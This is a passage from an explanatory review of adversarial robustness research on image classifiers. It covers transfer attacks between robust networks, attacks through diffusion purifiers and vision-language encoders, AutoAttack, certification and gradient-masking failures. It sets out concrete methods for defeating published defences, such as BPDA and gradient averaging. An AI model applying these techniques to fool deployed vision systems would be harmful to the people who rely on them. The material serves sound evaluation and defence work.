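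So the budget probably explains much of the disagreement, but I doubt it explains all of it, because the robust sources also differed. Awad's group trained theirs with a budget of only 2/255, which makes them mildly robust. The LGV results also hint that the degree of robustness matters. From the most robust source in the CIFAR-10 experiment, LGV added 89.5 points to the standard targets' error rate, almost as many as from a standard source (92.5). Fenaux and colleagues suggest that LGV's extra training, which includes no adversarial images, may make the source less robust.

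Matching also matters for testing, because researchers had usually benchmarked transfer attacks with standard sources only. On CIFAR-10, the best such attack added 4.61 points to the robust targets' error rate, while the best attack from a robust source added 17.19. Defenders gain little by hiding whether a network is defended. Fenaux and colleagues treated the choice of source and target as a game and found that a defender who reveals the choice loses at most about one point of accuracy to any of the nine attacks. In most of these games, the defender would usually choose a robust network anyway, so an attacker can guess the choice without being told.

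### Slightly robust sources

The idea that a slightly robust network is a better source for attacks goes back to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), which attacked standard CIFAR-10 networks with images computed on ResNet-50s of varying robustness. A small amount of robustness in the source helped untargeted attacks slightly and targeted attacks a great deal, but the advantage faded as robustness increased further.

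The same researchers studied this on ImageNet in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021). They assigned each photograph a random wrong class and counted an attack as successful only if the target network predicted that class. The attack's budget was 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, but the source networks were trained with budgets in the ℓ2 norm, where 0.1 is very small for an ImageNet photograph.

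| Target network | Standard source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception (convolutional) | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on images and captions) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Attacks transfer better when the source network is slightly robust, but worse when it is very robust. One explanation is that the source's robustness affects which features it shares with the target. A standard source relies on many fragile features that other networks may not have learned. A slightly robust source doesn't use the most fragile of these, but keeps features that standard networks also use. A very robust source doesn't use many of the features that a standard target relies on, so an attack computed on it doesn't change them.

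To test whether the source and target networks share features, Springer and colleagues altered one photograph until the source's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to a second, unrelated photograph. They then measured how similar the responses to these two images were in the target's last internal layer. With Xception as the target, the cosine similarity was 0.462 for a standard source, 0.594 for a source trained at 0.1, and 0.404 for a source trained at 5. The sharing of features therefore peaks at about the same level of source robustness as the attack's success.

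Against robust targets, trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, targeted attacks instead kept improving as the source network became more robust. This trend may not continue among sources that are already robust. Fenaux and colleagues picked ten robust CIFAR-10 networks, from the weakest to the strongest, and found no consistent relation between a source's robustness and how well its attacks worked against other robust networks.

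### Damaged pictures and shared weaknesses

A transferred attack can succeed for a dull reason. With a large enough budget, a perturbation may spoil the picture so much that many networks get it wrong, even if they have no particular weakness in common. Wang and colleagues argue that this inflates results at 16/255, including the 78.5% from the robust Swin-B. They propose four stricter protocols:

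- **A small budget.** The attacker may want any wrong label but has only 4/255 to spend. The strongest transfer attack they tested, OPS, succeeds 71.9% of the time from the standard ResNet-50 at 16/255, and 14.3% at 4/255.
- **A chosen wrong label.** The budget stays at 16/255, but the target must give one particular wrong answer, which general damage is unlikely to produce. OPS then succeeds 11.7% of the time.
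- **One architecture, two kinds of training.** The ResNet-50 pair is an example. If transfer came from the architecture, it should be strong between these two networks.
- **Only images that every network gets right beforehand.** Otherwise old mistakes count as successes. In the ImageNet experiment by Fenaux's group, robust targets mislabelled 30.04% of images after attacks from standard sources, which sounds substantial until one learns that they mislabelled 28.34% of the same images with no attack at all.

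A smaller budget also weakens attacks on a shared weakness, so the fall from 71.9% to 14.3% doesn't show how much of the original success came from damage. General damage can't explain all of the success at 16/255, because PGD on the standard ResNet-50 had the same budget as PGD on the robust Swin-B but fooled other standard networks only 6.2% of the time. The targeted attacks from 2021 are stronger evidence. Damage alone would rarely produce the one class out of a thousand that the attacker had picked, but attacks from the slightly robust source did so 77.2% of the time on Xception. More likely, an attack on a robust network changes parts of the picture that many other networks also use.

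Wang and colleagues also correct for the fact that some targets are harder to fool than others. Their normalised transfer rate divides the success of the transferred attack by the success of a fresh attack on the same target:

normalised transfer rate = transferred success / fresh success

For the standard-to-robust attack on the ResNet-50 pair, this is 0.4 / 32.2, or 1.2%. For the robust-to-standard attack, it is 5.6 / 100, or 5.6%.

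The correction matters most for transfer between robust networks. Wang's group computed PGD images on four robust architectures at 4/255 and tried each set on the other three. The average success rate was 5.8%, but this understates how well the attacks transfer, because even fresh attacks succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time on these networks. The twelve normalised rates average about 18%, and the highest, from Swin-B to ViT-B, is 32%.

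Images computed on the standard ResNet-50 had a normalised rate of only 1.2% against the robust version. This is evidence against the explanation that some images lie so close to a robust network's decision boundary that any perturbation would push them across, because the standard network's perturbations should then have worked too. Still, a rate of 5.8% is much lower than the paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", suggests, at least for classifiers.

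### Why robust networks would share weaknesses

If standard networks rely partly on non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, adversarial training should leave a network with the features that survive small perturbations. There may be fewer of these, and different networks may learn much the same ones. An attack that changes these features in one robust network would then change them in others too.

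Gradients offer a way to check. Suppose an attacker moves an image a short distance ε along the source network's gradient. The target's loss then changes by roughly

ε × (length of the target's gradient) × (cosine similarity of the two gradients)

If the two gradients are at right angles, their cosine similarity is 0 and the step does nothing to the target. To compare two networks, researchers average this similarity over many images.

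This formula also suggests why transfer between a standard and a robust network is asymmetric. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.1, and that the standard network's gradient has length 10 and the robust network's has length 1. A step computed on the robust network raises the standard network's loss by 10 × 0.1 × ε, or ε. A step computed on the standard network raises the robust network's loss by only 0.1ε. The similarity is the same in both directions, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the target's sensitivity.

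Wang and colleagues point to the location of the sensitive pixels, which are scattered over the whole picture in a standard network but concentrated on the object in a robust one. Much of a perturbation computed on a standard network therefore falls on pixels that a robust network ignores, while one computed on a robust network falls mostly on the object, where a standard network is sensitive too. The two explanations are compatible.

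Most entries in a robust network's gradient are close to zero, and their exact values may not mean much, so Wang and colleagues reduce each gradient to an adversarial sensitivity map. An entry becomes 0 if its size is at most 0.00001, and otherwise +1 or −1, matching its sign. They then take the cosine similarity of the networks' maps. For example, the maps (+1, −1, 0, +1) and (+1, −1, +1, 0) each have three nonzero entries and agree on two of them, so their similarity is 2/3.

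On real photographs, gradient similarity was close to zero between two standard networks and between a standard network and a robust one. Between two robust networks it was consistently positive, even when their architectures differed. Normalised transfer rates followed the same pattern. This is good evidence that attacks transfer better between networks with aligned gradients, as we would expect, since PGD follows those gradients. The results don't explain why adversarial training aligns them.

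Awad and colleagues used integrated gradients, the averaging method inside their attack, to see which pixels mattered most to a robust and a standard version of DenseNet121, another convolutional network. On a photograph of an ostrich, the robust version relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on the texture of the feathers and patches of background. This fits the idea of common, object-like features, though a few example pictures can't establish it.

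Networks can share weaknesses for reasons other than adversarial training. In the experiment by Fenaux's group, standard CIFAR-10 networks were extremely vulnerable to attacks computed on one another. Related architectures also share weaknesses. In Awad's results, adversarial images computed on a standard DenseNet121 cut the accuracy of the larger DenseNet201 to 8.45%, compared with 27.00% for images computed on a standard MobileNetV2. Architecture still mattered after adversarial training. The robust ViT-Base was 6.90% accurate on images computed on a smaller robust transformer, and between 16.80% and 21.50% on images computed on robust convolutional networks.

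### Robust image encoders and input cleaning

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in systems that answer questions about pictures, which use an image encoder to turn the picture into numbers and a language model to write the answer. They kept the language model fixed and switched the encoder between standard CLIP and three adversarially trained (robust) encoders, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, attacks computed on CLIP succeeded at most 0.6% of the time against the robust encoders. Attacks computed on one robust encoder succeeded 6.0% to 11.8% of the time against another.

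Those figures are small, but even a fresh attack on a robust encoder succeeded only 12.8% to 13.8% of the time. Between FARE and SimCLIP, the normalised transfer rates were 91% and 86%, so keeping one secret would do little to stop an attacker who had the other. Both were trained adversarially without labels, which may be why they match so closely.

The most severe results concern purifiers, defences that clean an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Wang and colleagues tested eight, all of which passed their output to the same standard ResNet-50. Three use simple methods: averaging neighbouring pixels, adding noise and blurring, or compressing the image as a JPEG. The other five use diffusion models to remove the perturbation.

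When PGD attacked only the classifier, it succeeded 16.5% of the time on average across the eight purifiers. The researchers then ran PGD through a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion method called DDIM, averaging the gradient over five random runs at each step. They used the resulting images unchanged against the other eight. With a budget of 4/255, the average success rate was 79.5%, and the lowest for any purifier was 58.0%. Purification alone caused errors on 7.3% of the images, so a small part of the success rate is not due to the attack. At 8/255, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time against every purifier.

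Such results suggest a weakness in defences that switch at random between several purifiers, because an attacker doesn't need to know which one is in use if the same image works against them all.

The attacker in this experiment had the weights of the classifier behind the purifiers, a considerable advantage that the attacks between separate classifiers didn't have. But sharing a classifier isn't enough for an attack to transfer. When the researchers computed the attack through the pixel-averaging filter instead of DDIM, with the same classifier behind it, success against DiffPure, one of the diffusion purifiers, fell from 63.6% to 7.4%.

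## What does a robust-accuracy score measure?

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly under every perturbation the attacker may use. Croce and colleagues use this definition for RobustBench. Nobody can compute the figure exactly for a network of useful size, because the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Every known exact method can take impractically long as the network grows.

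Researchers therefore estimate robust accuracy by attacking the network, and the estimate can only err on the high side. A successful perturbation proves that the network isn't robust on that image, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is, since a better search might have succeeded. If a network still labels 60% of images correctly under some attack, its true robust accuracy is at most 60%.

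The size of the error depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network under FGSM, about ten points higher than under their strongest PGD attack. The network was the same, so the difference comes entirely from PGD's better search for inputs that the network misclassifies.

### Pooling several attacks

Attacks often fail on different images, so running several and counting an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds gives a tighter bound. The table shows results for an invented network on ten images, where ✓ marks a correct answer.

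| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Attack C | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 70% |
| A, B and C pooled | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 40% |
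| Every permitted perturbation | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 30% |

No single attack brings the accuracy below 60%, but together they bring it to 40%. Averaging the three scores would give 63%, which is misleading because an attacker needs only one success per image. Croce and colleagues list such averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

Image 6 has an adversarial example that all three attacks miss, so the true robust accuracy is 30%. A fourth attack might find this example. Adding attacks can only lower the pooled score or leave it unchanged.

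### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack pools four attacks in this way. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because most papers tested their defences only with PGD or weaker attacks. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its loss function.

The opening attack, Auto-PGD, adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with steps of twice the budget, long enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at set points during a run of 100 steps. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. This lets the attack explore the permitted range before refining the result with shorter steps.

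This attack uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, and that gradient can vanish when the network's scores are scaled up. Suppose a network's three highest scores for an image are 10 for the correct class, then 6 and 2. The network assigns the correct class a probability of about 0.98, and PGD can use the gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which class the network predicts for any image, but the probability is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

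AutoAttack therefore runs Auto-PGD again with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (a logit is a raw score):

DLR = −(correct score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example this is −(10 − 6) / (10 − 2), or −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after the multiplication. One published ResNet-18 had 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% with the ratio loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the ratio loss and tries nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.

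Of the remaining two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, instead of the highest loss within the budget. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help, so it can still work where the gradients used by the other three are misleading.

For Mądry's network, the four attacks in this order gave accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%, and the pooled figure was 44.04%. Pooling the attacks fooled the network on only 24 more of the 10,000 images than the best single attack did. Square Attack, the weakest of the four here, was the strongest or tied for strongest on all nine networks for handwritten digits that Croce and Hein tested.

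Croce and Hein fixed all of AutoAttack's settings because even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines often ran weak tests. Every defence therefore faces the same attack, and nobody has to tune it. When they ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. For the remaining network, it came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which another group had obtained with a PGD attack that used 180 restarts and far more computation.

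A fixed attack may be weaker than one designed by someone who has studied a particular defence. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. RobustBench also has a column for the lowest accuracy found by any attack. It excludes types of network whose robustness AutoAttack tends to overestimate, such as those that make random choices while classifying.

### The record

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the 8/255 budget was 73.71%, for a network with 93.68% clean accuracy. (Another entry has a nominal 75.28%, but a later attack lowered it to 73.10%.) The record network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), is a 94-layer WideResNet trained partly on 300 million synthetic images. The leaderboard had 98 robust networks at the time. In a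 comparison published in July 2026, Bunzel also counted 98 and dated none of them later than 2024, so the record has probably stood for about two years.

Mądry's network now ranks 79th, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%, slightly below the 45.8% in the original paper. (Croce and Hein list the original figure as 47.04%, perhaps for a separately trained copy.) By contrast, eight of the 49 networks in their study lost more than 30 points under AutoAttack.

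Running PGD for longer is not a reliable substitute for AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network with 51.31% accuracy under 50 PGD steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack with a loss based on the difference between class scores instead of cross-entropy, and say that such an attack usually comes within about one percentage point of AutoAttack. The choice of loss may therefore matter more than the number of steps, though the two comparisons involve different networks.

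### Proving robustness

Certification approaches the true figure from below. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the network is right and a proof of its robustness succeeds. So:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

One method, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks the range of values that each unit can take under any permitted perturbation. Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by 2a − b, where a and b are the outputs of two units. If a always stays between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the lead is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, so no perturbation within the budget can change the answer.

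A proof can also fail for a robust image because the intervals don't capture how units vary together. If the lead is a − b + 0.1 and units a and b always have the same value, the lead is always 0.1. But if the intervals show only that both units lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the lead could be as low as −0.1, and the proof fails. In the ten-image example, such a method might certify only two of the three robust images, which would place the true figure between 20% and 40%.

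The two bounds can come very close when researchers train a network to be easy to certify. RobustBench lists a five-layer network with 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. But it labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) collects similar results for other training methods, including some at a smaller budget:

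| Method | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| TAPS | 8/255 | 49.1% | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |

None of these is the best certified result at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the unquestioned state of the art at that budget. A Lipschitz network has a built-in limit on how fast its scores can change as the input changes. If no score can change by more than the size of the perturbation, a perturbation of size ε can at most lower the correct class's score by ε and raise another class's score by ε. A lead of more than 2ε therefore proves that no perturbation of that size can change the prediction.

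Certified networks also tend to be small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which reports both bounds, uses seven-layer networks, in line with other recent work on certified training.

The leaderboard gives no certified figure for the record network, so 73.71% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. The network is still probably more robust than the certified networks in the table. Its robust accuracy would be as low as 35% only if undiscovered adversarial examples existed for more than half of the images it classified correctly under AutoAttack. That isn't impossible, but the error would be much larger than the one or two points that separate the results of strong attacks on well-studied networks.

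### Accuracy at other budgets

Robust accuracy also depends on the budget, so a single score is one point on a curve of accuracy against budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit network with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy stayed high up to that budget and dropped sharply just beyond it, a drop that a reader could not infer from the score at 0.3.

An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation can trace the whole curve. For each image, it returns a distance, and the robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. (Images that the network gets wrong without any attack have a distance of 0.) Here are invented distances for two networks on ten images, in units of 1/255:

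- Network P: 0, 1, 2, 3, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11
- Network Q: 0, 5, 6, 7, 7, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18

| Budget | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 60% | 90% |
| 8/255 | 60% | 50% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 50% |

A leaderboard that tests only at 8/255 would rank P above Q, although Q is far ahead at both of the other budgets.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured such curves for 30 published networks on 1,000 images each. They combined several attacks, including a version of Auto-PGD that shrinks the budget after each success and widens it after a failure. For each image, they kept the smallest distance that any attack found. Even the best search can miss a smaller perturbation, so the curve is again an upper bound.

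Rankings changed with the budget, though less than in the invented example. Scionis and colleagues found that all ten of their ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ norm as the budget varied, but they found only one pair that swapped places just beyond the standard budget and not before it. Much of the movement may come from smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more.

To rank networks without choosing a budget, they compare the area under each network's curve with that of an imaginary best defence that uses the most robust tested network for each image. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, the top network on this measure scored 87.7% and the runner-up 83.8%. At 8/255, the same top network came third, with 66.7% robust accuracy compared with 67.9% and 67.8% for the two leaders. The three networks differ there by only about a dozen images in 1,000, so the curves distinguish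 them more clearly than the usual score does.

AutoAttack is still slightly better for the usual score. The new combination of attacks was tested on 13 networks that weren't used to choose it. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of them and was 0.2 points weaker on average. Over the whole curve, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save computing time. If a new network's curve after a fast attack already lies below an established network's curve after a slow one, a researcher can reject the new network without running more attacks, which could only lower its curve. This shows which network does better under these attacks, but not which is truly more robust, because a better attack might lower the established network's curve too. Any leaderboard that ranks networks by upper bounds has the same limitation.

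Certified accuracy also falls as the perturbation budget grows. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* reports a Lipschitz network with 81.6% clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 70.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, 57.2% at 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255.

### Does an attacked image still show its original class?

A robust-accuracy curve loses its meaning when the perturbation budget is too large. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the brightness scale can turn any image uniformly grey, and then no classifier can do better than guessing. The standard budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the scale, and researchers have generally assumed that a change this small doesn't alter an image's true class.

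Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their record network got wrong, either without an attack or after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions and then the clean ones, noting each time whether their confidence was high or low. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also classified the attacked versions.

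The three people gave the original label for about 64% of the attacked images on average, and each did at least 21% worse than on the clean versions. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 attacked images were invalid. Most of these no longer showed any clear object. But in 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had produced something that looked like another class.

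If an attack turns a horse into a convincing deer, the benchmark still counts "deer" as an error, so a score of 100% may not be a sensible goal. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. People remain about 17 points ahead in both cases, so invalid images explain only part of the network's errors.

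The human estimate is rough. It comes from three members of the team that built the network, a small and unusual sample, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so tiny that they also misread more than a tenth of the clean versions. Nobody checked whether people would get the other 7,371 right. AutoAttack computed the perturbations on the network, so for the people this was a transfer attack. An attack aimed at human vision might fool them more often, so 90.46% is something like an upper bound on human robustness.

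The number of images that would be invalid for another network is also unclear, since each attack produces different images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks misled people more than attacks on standard networks did. Invalid images may therefore become more common as networks improve.

Their other evidence for a limit near 90% comes from training networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data. They fitted the loss with a formula of this form:

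loss = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. With perfect synthetic images, the remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The agreement with the human estimate is striking, but it could be partly luck. The formula extrapolates far beyond the WideResNets used to fit it, and other architectures or training methods might have a different limit. The definition of robust accuracy also allows a higher score, since a network could keep classifying a picture as a horse even when it now looks like a deer.

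Scaling up current methods won't raise robust accuracy even to 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training a network to match human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used to train their record network.

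## Can a network repel an attack and still have the weakness?

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because it computes several gradients per batch for each weight update. Training with FGSM needs only one gradient per attack, and the resulting networks often resist PGD too, at least for a while. Partway through an otherwise ordinary training run, such a network can lose almost all its robustness to PGD while still resisting FGSM. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting because the network has adapted to one attack.

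Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in unusual detail. Pan trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM, with a budget of 8/255. During a single pass through the data, accuracy under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) fell from 45% to 0.5%. Pan then repeated the training, saved the weights every 100 batches, and compared the last checkpoint before the collapse with the next one:

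| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD-10 perturbations | 0.82 | 0.00 |

At a cosine similarity of 0.82, FGSM's single step points in much the same direction as PGD's ten steps combined, so the network trains on images close to the worst case. At 0.00, the two directions are at right angles and the FGSM step does little harm, so the network is in effect training on clean images. Its clean accuracy therefore rises, and its robustness disappears.

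Finer measurements show that the attack deteriorates first. The cosine similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD-10 dropped. Images on which the correct class had the smallest lead tended to become vulnerable earliest.

After the collapse, the network still scored 86% accuracy against a three-step PGD attack. That should raise suspicion, since no network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scores above 75.28% under AutoAttack. One reason for the high score is that three steps of 2/255 can change a colour value by at most 6/255, so an attack starting from the clean image can't use the whole budget. Pan also points to the shape of the loss. If the correct class has a very large lead, the loss is almost flat around the image, and the gradient there is a poor guide to where the errors lie. Three steps are too few to leave this flat region, but with ten the attack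 can reach steeper parts of the loss and change direction.

Longer attacks can also miss much of the weakness. Pan also tried a more elaborate training method that still uses a single-step attack, and two of its four runs collapsed. Those two networks had about 25% accuracy under 50-step PGD but about 7.5% under AutoAttack.

### Why the training loss gives no warning

The trainer lowers the loss on FGSM images. This loss can be low because the network is robust or because FGSM has become bad at finding the network's errors, and the trainer can't tell which from the loss alone.

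Alongside the current weights, Pan kept a running average of them, covering roughly the last 2,000 updates at the chosen setting. The network with the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse, so Pan could draw a straight line from the weights of a robust network to those of a fragile one and test the networks in between. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value.

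Training moves the weights in directions that lower the loss. Where the loss is almost flat, training hardly pushes the weights back towards the robust network, so they can drift away from it.

To remedy this, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images (held back to monitor training) falls more than 8 points below its best value. When Pan added this rule to the more elaborate method, none of four runs collapsed, and the networks averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan calculates that with so few runs, the result is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The rule did not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually loses its robustness too.

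The remedy also relies on accuracy under PGD-10 dropping when a run collapses. In one of the two collapsed runs, accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images was still 59.2% at the end of training, although accuracy under 50-step PGD on the test images was only 25.6%. Pan knows of no measurement on the validation images that would have detected the collapse.

### Shattered, flat and random gradients

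Catastrophic overfitting is a case of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. In FGSM training this happens by accident. In other cases it results from the design of a defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call these cases "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and describe three kinds.

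A shattered gradient is one that doesn't exist or is wrong, often because the defence contains a step that jumps between values. For example, suppose a network classifies a single grey pixel and is right as long as the value it receives is above 94. The clean value is 100 and the budget is 8, so an attacker can cause an error by lowering the pixel to 92. Now suppose the defender rounds the pixel to the nearest multiple of 10 before passing it to the network. Values close to 100 all become 100, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. But the weakness remains, because 92 is rounded to 90, which the network still gets wrong.

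Athalye and colleagues solve this by keeping the rounding when computing the network's answer but leaving it out when computing the gradient. This works because the rounded value is always close to the original. In the example, PGD then lowers the pixel by 2 at each step and succeeds at the third, when the pixel reaches 94 and is rounded to 90. The general method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), replaces any operation that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth approximation, but only when computing the gradient.

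Flat gradients can result from a very long chain of computations. The gradient of a chain is a product with one factor per step, and fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵. Factors larger than 1 can make the gradient explode instead, which is no more useful. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative network to move each image towards a more probable one before classifying it. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and considered an attack through the whole chain impractical. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to bypass the chain when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 9%.

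Random gradients come from defences that change something at random each time they classify an image. A step that helps the attacker under one random draw may not help under the next, but the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. This cancels much of the noise and keeps what the draws have in common. One defence resized each image at random and added a border of random width. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack over many more random choices "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices, accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

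### Twenty-two published defences

These examples come from a survey of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to have white-box robustness, and none came with a proof. Athalye and colleagues found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, one in the form Mądry and colleagues had proposed, and the new attacks did not reduce the accuracy of either below the claimed level.

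Two years later, nearly every new defence was tested with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of that defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still circumvented all thirteen defences it studied, which came from three leading conferences. Circumventing a defence here means reducing accuracy substantially below the original claim. For most of the thirteen, accuracy fell to the level of a network without the defence.

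All thirteen defences failed, but this doesn't estimate how often published defences fail, because Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas and took only one for each idea. They did choose the defences before attacking them, though, and they report every result. Their attacks needed only well-known techniques, which the defences' designers had not used in the right way.

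One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), masks its gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are the largest, which makes the network's scores jump. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the correct class's lead along a random direction, it jumped between plateaus even though the pixels changed by no more than 0.1%. A gradient computed on one plateau contains no information about these jumps.

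k-WTA's designers had reported 50.0% accuracy for a ResNet-18 that combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around the image, which smooths out the jumps to reveal the overall trend, and the accuracy fell to 0.16%. For comparison, Pan lists 44.33% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training at almost the same budget.

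The defence therefore removed most of the benefit of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues had earlier found a milder case with thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to reach 80% accuracy, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone.

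The likely reason is the same as in catastrophic overfitting. If a defence makes the attack inside the training loop fail, the network trains on images that are far from the worst case.

### When a fixed set of attacks is wrong

AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a defence with an unusual component. Three defences on RobustBench show how far the AutoAttack score can be above the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

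MeanSparse, which researchers add to a robust network after training, removes small deviations of the network's internal features from their average. The second defence passes the features through a neural ODE, a component that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The third is k-WTA, used here in an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. The table also includes a second MeanSparse network and one from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard. The last column gives the lowest known accuracy of the network to which the researchers added the component.

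| Defence | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Base network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, on the record network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, on another network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-WTA, CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% | none listed |

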